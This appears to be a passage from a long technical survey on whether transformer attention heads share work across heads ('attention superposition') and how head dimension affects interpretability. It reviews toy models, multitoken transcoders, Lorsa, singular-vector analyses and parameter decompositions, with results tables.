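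Although this looked like ten units in two heads, a single head can solve the task by attending equally to both signal tokens. For each signal token, the head gives 3 points to the pair made of that token twice and 2 points to every other pair containing it. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair 3–4 gets 4 points, 3–3 and 4–4 get 3 each, and every other pair gets at most 2. The head needs only four dimensions, enough to tell the four tokens apart. One of the researchers who built the model later largely accepted the criticism.

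### Five attention units in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a third toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They fixed the units in advance, which avoids having to guess them. They generated five attention units, each with its own attention pattern $A^u$ and OV matrix $W^u$, both mostly zeros. The correct output is the five units' combined output, passed through a ReLU.

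The model has to reproduce this output with only two heads. It receives the five attention patterns and learns a table of numbers, two for each unit, that mixes them into two patterns. It uses the same table to mix the five OV matrices into two. Each unit $u$ therefore has a strength in the first head and a strength in the second, which one can draw as an arrow $m_u$ in a plane. Multiplying everything out gives the output before the ReLU, where $x$ holds the vectors of all the tokens:

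$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\,(m_u \cdot m_v)\;A^u\,x\,W^v$$

The terms with $u = v$ are the ones the model should produce, and they have the right strength if every arrow has length one. In the other terms, the model attends where unit $u$ should attend but copies what unit $v$ should copy. The size of this error depends on the dot product of two arrows, just as interference between features does. Five arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, for example, the dot product is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

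When the OV matrices were sparse, the trained models arranged the five units in a pattern that strongly reminded the researchers of the regular shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This mostly did not happen with dense matrices, probably because sparse matrices write to few entries, so the stray terms less often fall on entries that another unit writes to.

This model is the clearest case of more units than heads, but it is also the least like a real attention layer. It receives the correct attention patterns as input, so it doesn't have to work out where to attend. The mixed patterns can contain negative numbers, which a softmax never produces. The researchers also describe no limit on the rank of the mixed OV matrices, so nothing in the model corresponds to head dimension. The model shows that sharing heads can help when there are too few of them, but not how head width affects sharing.

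### Gated attention blocks

Another group of researchers tried to undo the sharing. They trained a gated attention block to reproduce the outputs of an already trained attention layer. The block has twice as many heads as the layer, and each head has a small additional set of queries and keys. The dot product of these queries and keys, clamped between 0 and 1, acts as a gate on the attention between two tokens. A penalty discourages several heads from having open gates for the same pair of tokens, and it is larger for two half-open gates than for one fully open gate.

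The tests of this used models trained on skip-trigrams that share a first token. A layer with four heads had learned five trigrams. Four worked through one head each, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated block, every trigram had one head that was enough by itself, so removing any or all of the other heads did not change the prediction. The method also worked for three trigrams in two heads and for four trigrams in three heads.

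The gates address only one kind of sharing, in which heads in the same layer attend from the same token to the same earlier token. They would miss the pair-naming model, whose heads attend to different tokens, and any unit that spans two layers. The experiment also added the penalty and the extra heads at the same time, so it can't show whether extra heads alone would have been enough.

### How many GPT-2 heads have several jobs

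Toy models show what can happen, while surveys of trained language models show how common it is. The estimate by Kissane and colleagues that at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic depends on a strict rule. A head counted as possibly monosemantic only if all ten of the features most closely tied to it were related. Fourteen of the 144 heads met this standard, and the other 130 make up 90.3 percent. An earlier write-up of the survey, which also puts the share above 90 percent, divides the heads more finely. It lists the first three groups in this table, and the last row is what remains of the 144:

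| The head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 81.9 percent in the last row is consistent with the estimate of at least 90 percent. The higher figure counts every head that had fewer than ten related features, while the lower one excludes heads that came close to ten and heads with exactly two functions.

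Whether a head had one job or several was sometimes a matter of judgement. The ten features of one head in layer 5 all tracked the topic of the text, but the topics were unrelated, so the researchers labelled it polysemantic. One could also say that it has a single job, keeping track of context. The researchers tested another label by experiment. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it both copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completes web addresses. When they removed each head in the layer in turn, removing head 2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

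The survey can show that one head has several jobs, but not that one job uses several heads. Kissane and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer joined end to end. The direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ therefore has a segment $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and they measured the head's share in the feature as

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

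They chose the ten features with the highest share, deliberately picking ones that depend mostly on one head. They acknowledge that this choice misses anything heads do jointly.

They also found that two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which had seemed redundant, respond to different patterns. Both perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to what came next. One mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, while the other needs only one. When the researchers altered the text so that only the last token matched, the first head's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's stayed at 0.43.

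### What one head can hide

Luger and colleagues checked that the Claude Haiku 3.5 head that handles years, split words and line breaks has three separate jobs. They plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most, and all three plots showed a distinct cluster for each job. The same plots for the head that picks out answers to multiple-choice questions showed one continuous cloud.

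Luger and colleagues expect that a good method for breaking down attention layers would split the head that does three jobs into three units. They suggest testing this directly by finding weights for three separate heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head. If those heads could be much narrower than the original, that would support the idea that smaller heads could separate its jobs.

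Another of their heads would be hard to read at any size. It tends to attend from a place name to places that don't belong with it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the vector at that "a", and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head attended to the "a" because of what the earlier head had written there, so the token alone could not explain the attention.

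Luger and colleagues suspect that some units use several heads at once but say that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that becomes clear only when one looks at several heads together. The factual recall that *Summing Up the Facts* describes doesn't qualify, because it depends on several heads but each of them makes sense by itself. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads in Pythia-2.8b raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy. Others raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Italy scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score.

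### Measuring how much heads share

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported broader but less conclusive evidence from trained models. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Most figures are approximate, and the main measurements come from a single model size with 18 layers.

Their first idea was to replace an attention layer with one that has many more heads, trained to give the same outputs, in the hope that each new head would be one attention unit. To keep the heads simple, they considered a penalty for each head of the form

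$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, a smooth substitute for the rank of a matrix. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and suppose that each independent direction adds 1 to the norm. Four unrelated skip-trigrams in one head then cost $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$, but in four separate heads they cost only 4, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that matches on four directions and copies four others also costs 8. Splitting it into heads with one direction each would take 16 heads, one for every combination, at a total cost of 16, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. The new heads would thus vary in size according to the unit.

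Some of the new heads implemented particular skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers thought the most likely cause was difficulties in training, which they could not solve, so they turned to narrower questions.

### Multitoken transcoders

Their main tool was the multitoken transcoder, a network that imitates an attention layer using a large set of learned features. It takes over the attention patterns of the original heads and learns how to combine them. Its output at token $i$ is

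$$o_i \approx \sum_u d_u \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_a \ell_{u,a}\,A^a_{ij}\Big) f_u(x_j)$$

The formula describes three steps:

1. An encoder calculates the strength $f_u(x_j)$ of each feature $u$ at each earlier token $j$.
2. The feature moves to the current token by means of its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns $A^a$. The numbers $\ell_{u,a}$ say how much it uses each head, and some of them can be negative. An additional pattern lets a feature stay where it is.
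3. A decoder writes the feature's direction $d_u$ into the output.

A transcoder with 100,000 features found many that were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction, and many of them had nearly identical mixtures of heads. (Low-rank sparse attention, a related method, learns new attention patterns instead of reusing the old ones.)

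To measure attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder in which every feature had to use a single head. To reach the same error as the first kind, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also more often linked tokens with no apparent connection. The researchers said these results made them moderately more confident that attention superposition occurs.

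"Moderate" seems right, because polysemantic heads could produce a similar result even if every unit used only one head. Suppose one head attends to both years and line breaks, and another attends only to line breaks. A transcoder can isolate the first head's attention to years by subtracting the second head's pattern. The resulting feature would use two heads, although only one attends to years. A transcoder limited to one head couldn't do this, so its features would combine years and line breaks, which are apparently unrelated.

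The researchers also asked whether where a head attends is tied to what it copies. They compared transcoder features with features from ordinary sparse autoencoders, which are trained without regard to attention, and moved each autoencoder feature through the head that carried it most. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner. In a second comparison, features learned without regard to attention were much harder to interpret when moved through single heads, and for most settings they gave a similar or worse fit. This suggests that an attention unit should include both a QK and an OV side.

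### Units across layers and of many sizes

Representations may also be shared across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layer 4, of layer 10, and of both together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones to reach the same error. They regard this as significant evidence that attention layers share representations.

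This result is weaker evidence that one unit operates across two layers. Both layers read from the same residual stream, so if the text is in French, the values in layer 4 and layer 10 may both reflect that, and a joint dictionary can represent it once instead of twice. The researchers also chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so the two may have more in common than most pairs of layers.

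The result most relevant to head size is about how many value dimensions each behaviour uses. A skip-trigram needs only one because it always raises the same prediction, while induction needs many because it has to copy whatever token it finds. If all behaviours were of these two kinds, a designer might combine very narrow heads with a few wide ones. A transcoder feature writes in only one direction, so a behaviour with many dimensions should appear as a cluster of features with the same mixture of heads. The researchers therefore expected many small clusters and a few large ones. Instead, they found clusters of every size, and the number of clusters fell smoothly as size increased. Changing how many clusters they asked for made little difference, and an autoencoder trained on two layers showed the same pattern. Cluster size is only a rough measure of dimension, since several features in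 a cluster could point in similar directions, but there was no sign of a natural size for a head.

None of this explains why a head attends where it does, because transcoders take the attention patterns as given. To study this, the researchers tried to rebuild a head's attention scores as a sum of matched pairs, each with one query feature and one key feature. With one-dimensional features, they could not closely match the real patterns while using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features were available. Some of these were quite specific, such as features for induction on surnames or on syllables starting with C or K. The researchers suspect that one-dimensional features aren't enough.

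### A behaviour that spans most of a layer

The best evidence so far that a single behaviour can be spread across many heads comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces matter for any given input, and it requires the output to stay the same when the method removes the others in the most damaging combination it can find. This test guards against misleading circuits of the kind that the February replication got from pruning.

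Bushnaq and colleagues split a layer's query and key matrices into pieces that could each span all the heads or sit in just one, and found that none was confined to a single head. This doesn't prove that the heads work together, so they traced a specific behaviour, attending to the previous token. One head in the layer would normally be labelled a "previous token head" because about 60 percent of its attention goes to that token. But the behaviour came from one query piece and one key piece, which were each active on more than 96 percent of tokens and also interacted in other heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

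The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In most of the layer's heads, the two together direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The "previous token head" thus has at least two functions and shares both with other heads, as proponents of the third view would expect.

There are still two reasons for caution. First, Bushnaq and colleagues haven't shown true superposition, which requires a layer to carry out more computations than it has heads. They distinguish this from a computation that merely uses several heads. Second, the two pieces behind the previous-token behaviour are active almost all the time. If several heads had separate previous-token mechanisms that always ran together, there would be few inputs on which to tell them apart, and a method that rewards using few pieces might merge them.

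The heads seem to copy different information. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared which parts of the residual stream each head reads, the overlap was mostly no greater than for random matrices. They suggest that the layer uses several heads because together they can read more information from the previous token than one could. If so, head dimension partly explains why this behaviour is spread across heads.

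### Whether resizing would help

If Bushnaq and colleagues are right about why such behaviours are spread across heads, narrower heads would spread them across more heads. Suppose a behaviour has to copy 300 dimensions of information. In a layer as wide as GPT-2 small's, it would need at least 5 of 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, or at least 19 of 48 heads with 16 dimensions each. The share of the layer is about the same, but a researcher would have to recognise that 19 heads belong together instead of 5.

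The effect could be the opposite for small units. A skip-trigram fits into a very narrow head, and having more heads reduces the need for units to share one. Since Jermyn and colleagues found behaviours of every size, narrower heads might separate some units and break up others. They suggest giving the features of future transcoders a range of dimensions, as if attention heads came in different sizes.

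None of these studies of trained language models varied head size, so they can't show which effect is larger. Among the toy models, only the pair-naming one allows a comparison across head sizes. Two heads could solve that task with one dimension each, but with fewer than three dimensions, they sometimes divided their attention between tokens in ways that the researchers found much harder to follow. With four or more dimensions, one head would have been enough, but the task was still split between the two heads.

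## How many dimensions one attention operation needs

Narrower heads could separate attention units or break them up, depending on how many dimensions each unit needs. A 64-dimensional head has room for a dozen units that need 5 dimensions each, but it is already about the right size for a unit that needs 60. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure this number by dividing trained attention layers into smaller parts. Their results suggest that the number is different for where a head attends (the QK side) than for what it copies (the OV side).

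### Thousands of heads with one value each

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made the finest division. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is a replacement layer that receives the same input as an original attention layer and learns to produce the same output. In Pythia-160M it has about 6,000 heads per layer where the model has 12, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has about 32,000 where the model has 32. Each new head works as follows:

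1. It computes queries, keys and an attention pattern $A_{ij}$ in the usual way. These vectors keep the original head dimension, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama.
2. It reads a single number from each earlier token, $v_j = w_V \cdot x_j$, where an ordinary head reads 64 or 128.
3. It averages these numbers into one activation, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j$.
4. If its activation is among the 64 largest at that token (128 in Llama), it adds $z_i\,w_O$ to the output. Otherwise it adds nothing.

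A Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so it has much less room for unrelated results than a wide head. Step 3 is also a sum, which shows how much each earlier token contributed to the activation.

The 6,000 heads share only 96 separate attention patterns, though. If each head had its own queries and keys, one layer would need nearly 600 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the original, so He and colleagues let every 64 heads in Pythia share one set. That gives eight patterns for each original head, the same ratio as in Llama, where 128 heads share each set. The researchers acknowledge that a group of heads with a shared pattern is almost the same as an ordinary head whose value dimensions switch on and off separately. Lorsa thus cuts the OV side into single dimensions but leaves the QK side about as wide as before.

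### Why the queries and keys stayed wide

When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys in their replacement for a Pythia-160M attention layer fewer than the original 64 dimensions, it became much worse at reproducing the layer, on texts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. This kept them from the ideal of using one dimension on the QK side too. They held the number of weights constant, so a replacement with narrower queries and keys had more separate attention patterns, but the extra patterns did not make up for the lost width.

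A single attention unit may need many query-key dimensions. Induction is a plausible case, since it has to work for any token that might come up.

But the result could also reflect how hard it is to reproduce a wide head. Suppose an original head attends to both years and line breaks. Its softmax divides attention between them, so a strong match with a year leaves less for every line break. A narrow head that attends only to line breaks would get these shares wrong. Reproducing the original head could therefore take all 64 dimensions even if each job needs only a few. A model trained with narrow heads from the start would not have this problem, because it has no wide head to reproduce.

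New attention patterns also seem to add little. Lorsa failed to account for 12.4 percent of the variation in the layer's output when its queries and keys were fixed at the original model's, and 11.3 percent when it learned its own from scratch. He et al. take the difference as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original patterns lack. If so, the addition is small, and Lorsa mostly divides up the values.

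### What the small heads do

Many of the new heads have specific, recognisable functions. In Pythia-160M, separate Lorsa heads perform induction for last names, for abbreviations, for the word "you" and for Italian text. In Llama-3.1-8B, six heads carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the end of the sum. Three of them respond to the first number: one if it lies between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8, a combination that only 36 satisfies.

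He et al. compared Lorsa heads with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same size. GPT-4o wrote a description of each head or feature from examples, then used the description to predict its behaviour on other text. They scored predictions of the tokens on which it was active and of the earlier tokens it drew on, which gave 24 comparisons across Pythia's 12 layers. Lorsa heads scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15. At the significance threshold they used, about one of the 24 comparisons would show a difference by chance, so the small heads look about as easy to describe as SAE features. The comparison leaves out the original heads, so it doesn't measure how much splitting them helped.

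Lorsa also gives an estimate of how often a unit is spread over several original heads. For each Lorsa head, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of its output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

According to the main text, about 25 percent of units are spread over multiple heads, but in this table, from the paper's appendix, the share is about half. The 25 percent figure matches only the share of units that need three or more heads. The 90 percent rule is also strict, because a unit that gets 85 percent of its output from one head counts as spread. The Lorsa head for "you" is clearly spread, since it draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 that both perform induction.

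Most Lorsa heads are never active, so 6,000 is not an estimate of how many units a layer contains. A follow-up, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), tries to improve the initialization by dividing the Lorsa heads evenly among the original heads and starting each group in the directions its original head actively uses.

### Natural divisions inside one head

Another approach leaves the head as it is and looks for divisions in its weights. A method called singular value decomposition rewrites $W_{QK}$ as a sum of simple pieces, so that the attention score becomes (again leaving out the square root)

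$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m=1}^{d_{head}} \sigma_m\,(u_m \cdot x_i)(t_m \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair of singular vectors matches one direction in the current token, $u_m$, with one in the earlier token, $t_m$. The singular value $\sigma_m$ sets the pair's weight in the attention score. Unlike the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which can change without affecting the scores, the singular vectors depend only on $W_{QK}$. They are also orthogonal on each side, which makes them a less arbitrary place to look for a head's functions.

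Singular vectors needn't correspond to anything meaningful, however. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when they do in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, with one attention head of 10 dimensions. The head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the current token and another was in the earlier token. After training, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. The task therefore used one of the head's ten dimensions. The other 18 features had moved to directions at right angles to those two, which reduced interference.

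In a larger model with 20 feature pairs, each pair also got its own singular vectors. When there were more pairs than head dimensions, most singular vectors still lined up with features, but the least important features shared singular vectors. Franco and colleagues also proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and the head uses only one pair, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

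The features in a real language model are unknown, so they tested the idea indirectly. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features line up with singular vectors, then a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. They examined GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. In Pythia, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough.

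That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the smallest number of terms that add up to the total, and negative terms make the total smaller. If the 64 terms were random numbers of both signs, four or fewer would be enough about two times in three. A control experiment by Franco and colleagues is more convincing. During training, the attention came to depend on fewer singular vectors, but this trend vanished when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, so the directions themselves matter. In several heads, the largest terms came from some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the dimensions with the largest singular values can miss important ones.

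In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used singular vectors to interpret all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. A language model described the top three singular vectors on each side of every head. For head 25 in layer 11, it described one pair as responding to words about festivals on the query side and to months, holidays and seasonal events on the key side. It described another pair as responding to places, including phrases such as "from" plus a place name on the query side and abbreviations such as "NY" and "TX" on the key side. In a text about Halloween, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting the singular value of the holiday pair to zero weakened that attention.

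So this head has at least two unrelated readings within the top three of its 64 dimensions. There could be many more, but Cho and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Many singular vectors got descriptions that predicted nothing, and language models can write plausible descriptions even for random directions. A singular vector may also mix several features, or one feature may need several singular vectors. Cho and colleagues looked only at the largest singular values, so they may also have missed some of the dimensions that Franco and colleagues found most important.

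### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

Singular vectors come from the weights alone. Anthropic researchers start from the features present in a particular text. If the current token's vector is a sum of features $w_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the earlier token's is a sum of features $w_b$ with strengths $g_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$x_i^\top\,W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\,g_b\;w_a^\top\,W_{QK}\,w_b$$

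A few other terms cover constant offsets and what the features don't capture. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses features from sparse autoencoders and lists the pairs by size, so a researcher can see why a head attended to a token.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later reaches "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of query-key pair contributed independently: "Mary" on the query side matched "the token after Mary" on the key side, and names of aunts or uncles matched each other. The cross terms were weak, so copying "Sue" used at least two dimensions. They call this account greatly oversimplified because other pairs also contributed, including a general preference for names.

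In a simpler text about an Aunt Sally, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the 3 to 10 percent of heads that mattered most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered common names for aunts instead. Induction in a large model therefore seems to combine several clues, each with its own query-key dimensions.

Some of the heads that Kamath and colleagues found appear to need far more dimensions. The model used "concordance heads", which attend when the current token agrees with the earlier one, to help check whether a banana is yellow and whether 18 + 5 = 23. Their $W_{QK}$ matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that these heads compare tokens in many directions and that agreement in each direction raises the attention score. Such a comparison is a single general operation that uses many dimensions, like the nearest-neighbour search that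 favours wide heads. But it may be divisible, because the researchers suspect that several concordance heads each check different aspects of a statement.

The method explains scores but not attention itself, because a token gets attention only if its score is higher than those of the other tokens. A researcher still has to find by hand the features that keep the other scores low. The list of feature pairs can also be very long, since a hundred active features on each side give 10,000 pairs.

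### When the job is larger than the head

A head can do a job in fewer dimensions than the job seems to require, but this makes the head harder to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) showed this with single heads of 8 or 16 dimensions. Each head had to pick which of 16 items matched a request on two hidden properties. Each property was a list of 2 to 12 independent numbers. If the first had 3 numbers and the second had 5, the head needed 8 dimensions to keep them all separate.

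To find where a head stored each of two properties, Lee and colleagues compared query-key products when that property matched and when it didn't, keeping the other property the same. The difference isolates one property, and the rank of the difference gives the number of dimensions that property takes up. The method worked when both properties fitted into the head, but when they didn't, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the right numbers.

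The heads still performed surprisingly well. When the properties were lists of plus and minus signs, accuracy stayed at 99 percent in all settings. When the properties were continuous, it fell to around 85 percent, but only in heads with 8 dimensions. Lee and colleagues think the softmax makes this compression possible, because the right item only has to score higher than the others. Making a head narrower than its task requires can therefore create superposition inside it, and this may not show in the head's accuracy.

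In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method found low-rank parts of the query-key space for a word's category and for binding, which means tracking which items in a text go together. It can find only properties that a researcher thinks to test, so it can't reveal how many other properties share the same head.

### Comparing images in about ten dimensions

The theoretical case for wide heads relies on comparisons in which every direction matters. A model may avoid such comparisons by first compressing its data, as de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* They tested Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, by giving it nine labelled pictures from three classes and asking it to classify a tenth. They searched for the directions in which pictures of the same class were most similar.

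The comparison took place in about 10 effective dimensions (a count that gives less weight to directions with little influence), and these were the same for classes as different as aircraft and food. The model's heads used about 90 effective dimensions out of 128 on average. Removing the 15 most important directions of the comparison at one layer lowered accuracy from 82.4 percent to 69.5, while removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9 points.

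Comparing the pictures took 32 dimensions when they entered the language model but only 10 by the middle layers, with similar accuracy. Early layers had arranged the pictures so that a few directions were enough, which was not true of the random points in the nearest-neighbour task. A 16-dimensional head could have made most of this comparison. Accuracy after the removal was still about twice what guessing would give, so the model must have had other ways to compare the pictures.

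These figures suggest that a typical head in this model has room for several operations of this size. They don't show that it performs several, because it could instead use its 90 dimensions for one larger operation.

### Counting the parts of a whole layer

The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues can be used to compare the QK and OV sides directly. Their small language model has six heads of 128 dimensions in each layer, so queries, keys and values each have 768 dimensions in total. In the layer they studied most closely, they found 15 active one-dimensional pieces in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix.

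The individual behaviours show the same imbalance between a simple decision about where to attend and the varied information available to copy. One query piece, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mostly for "there", to detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". This unit has one query direction and two key directions, and it sits mainly in a single head. Only one key piece directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, but it is often active along with at least 17 value pieces, including ones for commas, opening brackets and indentation.

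Queries and keys with 16 dimensions may be too narrow for this layer, even though its 15 query pieces suggest that no head needs more than 15 query-key dimensions to reproduce its scores. This model encodes position by rotation, and a 16-dimensional head has only 8 rotating pairs instead of 64. Attending to the previous token requires a score that changes sharply with distance, which may take many pairs even when only one query piece and one key piece are involved. This could also explain part of Lorsa's trouble with narrow queries and keys.

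The decomposition is also incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces they judged important for each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to about 3.0, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition could have missed some weak query directions. The layer may also be unusually simple, since it has 848 active pieces, while the other three layers have between 1,943 and 3,709.

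### Two widths instead of one

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that a head's queries and keys must have the same length, because the head takes their dot product, but its values can have a different length. GPT-3 uses 128 dimensions for all three, while some newer models use different lengths. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), Kimi-VL has heads of 128 dimensions and an additional 64-dimensional key for position, so its queries and keys are wider than its values.

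Measurements of trained models suggest instead that queries and keys can be narrow. *Loki* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, it took few dimensions to account for 90 percent of the variation in queries and keys, but nearly all of the available dimensions to do so for values. The paper's explanation is that queries and keys only have to produce one number per pair of tokens, whereas values carry the content.

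Spare dimensions can be hard to remove after training, though. *RACE* (2026) compares ways of cutting the queries and keys of Qwen2.5-7B to 64 dimensions while leaving the values at 128. With the same widths, one method reached a perplexity of 10 (lower is better) and "Thin Keys, Full Values" reached 51, so it evidently matters a great deal which dimensions are kept.

For interpretability, the case for narrowing the values may be stronger. All of a head's value dimensions share one attention pattern, so a head with 64 of them can copy 64 different properties from the same token. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of a head, because anyone can plot an attention pattern but the entries of a value vector need not mean anything. This understates how opaque the QK circuit is, since a plot shows where a head attends but not why. But the features that matter most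 for a head's output aren't necessarily the ones that determine its attention, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes in its study of GPT-2 small.

The two aims therefore lead to opposite designs. *Loki*'s measurements favour low-dimensional keys and full-dimensional values, while Lorsa uses full-dimensional keys and one-dimensional values. These designs conflict less than they seem to, because *Loki* measured everything a head copies and Lorsa divides that total into units. Values that fill all 64 dimensions could belong to one unit that copies whole tokens or to dozens of units that copy one property each.

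A designer could try either without changing the number of weights, which is $2\,h\,d_{model}(d_k + d_v)$ if $d_v$ is the length of the values. For a layer as wide as GPT-2 small's, these three designs all have 2,359,296 weights:

| Heads | Query-key dimension | Value dimension | Total key dimension | Total value dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 768 | 768 |
| 24 | 48 | 16 | 1,152 | 384 |
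| 24 | 16 | 48 | 384 | 1,152 |

The second design leaves each head less room for unrelated outputs, but the layer can copy only half as much. A behaviour that copies many properties, such as induction, would have to use several heads. The third keeps the copying in one head and simplifies the decision about where to attend, at the risk of superposition among the queries and keys. Most comparisons of head size change both dimensions at once, so they can't show which one matters. Tokui and colleagues varied them separately, but they measured accuracy and not how many jobs each head did.

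## Whether models with more, narrower heads are in fact easier to read

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether narrower heads are easier to read. Such a test would involve training several language models that differ only in head dimension and counting the unrelated jobs each head does. Gao and colleagues varied head dimension but measured only loss. Other comparisons change the number of heads but not their size, or use models that differ in many other ways. The closest experiment used a small language model with an unusual design.

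### Four heads or sixteen at the same width

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two to make a model's parts easier to tell apart. Attention layers write only to a token stream, initialized with the token embeddings, and MLP layers write only to a context stream, initialized at zero. Attention computes queries and keys from the sum of the two streams, but values from the token stream alone.

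They also restricted how heads exchange information. Kerce and Fox gave each head its own slice of the stream and compared three rules for the value and output matrices:

- Dense mixing is the ordinary arrangement, with no restriction.
- Independent mixing lets a head read and write only its own slice.
- Kronecker mixing lets a head use other slices, but only as wholes, with one number for each pair of heads. With six heads, this takes 36 numbers per matrix instead of 266,256.

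The basic model had 6 layers, 6 heads per layer and a residual width of 516, and it learned from grade-school teaching materials.

| Value and output matrices | MLP matrices | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Restricting the attention layers alone raised loss by at most 3.3 percent, and more than half of the largest increase came from the MLP layers. The dense model in this table already has two streams, so the increases don't include the loss added by splitting the stream. In a separate experiment, splitting it raised loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5 percent.

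Kerce and Fox then varied the number of heads under Kronecker mixing, at a stated width of 512. Their specialization score is higher when heads attend to different places. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, so lower entropy means the head concentrates on fewer tokens.

| Heads | Width ÷ heads | Loss | Specialization score | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
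| 6 | 85.3 | 2.84 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 42.7 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

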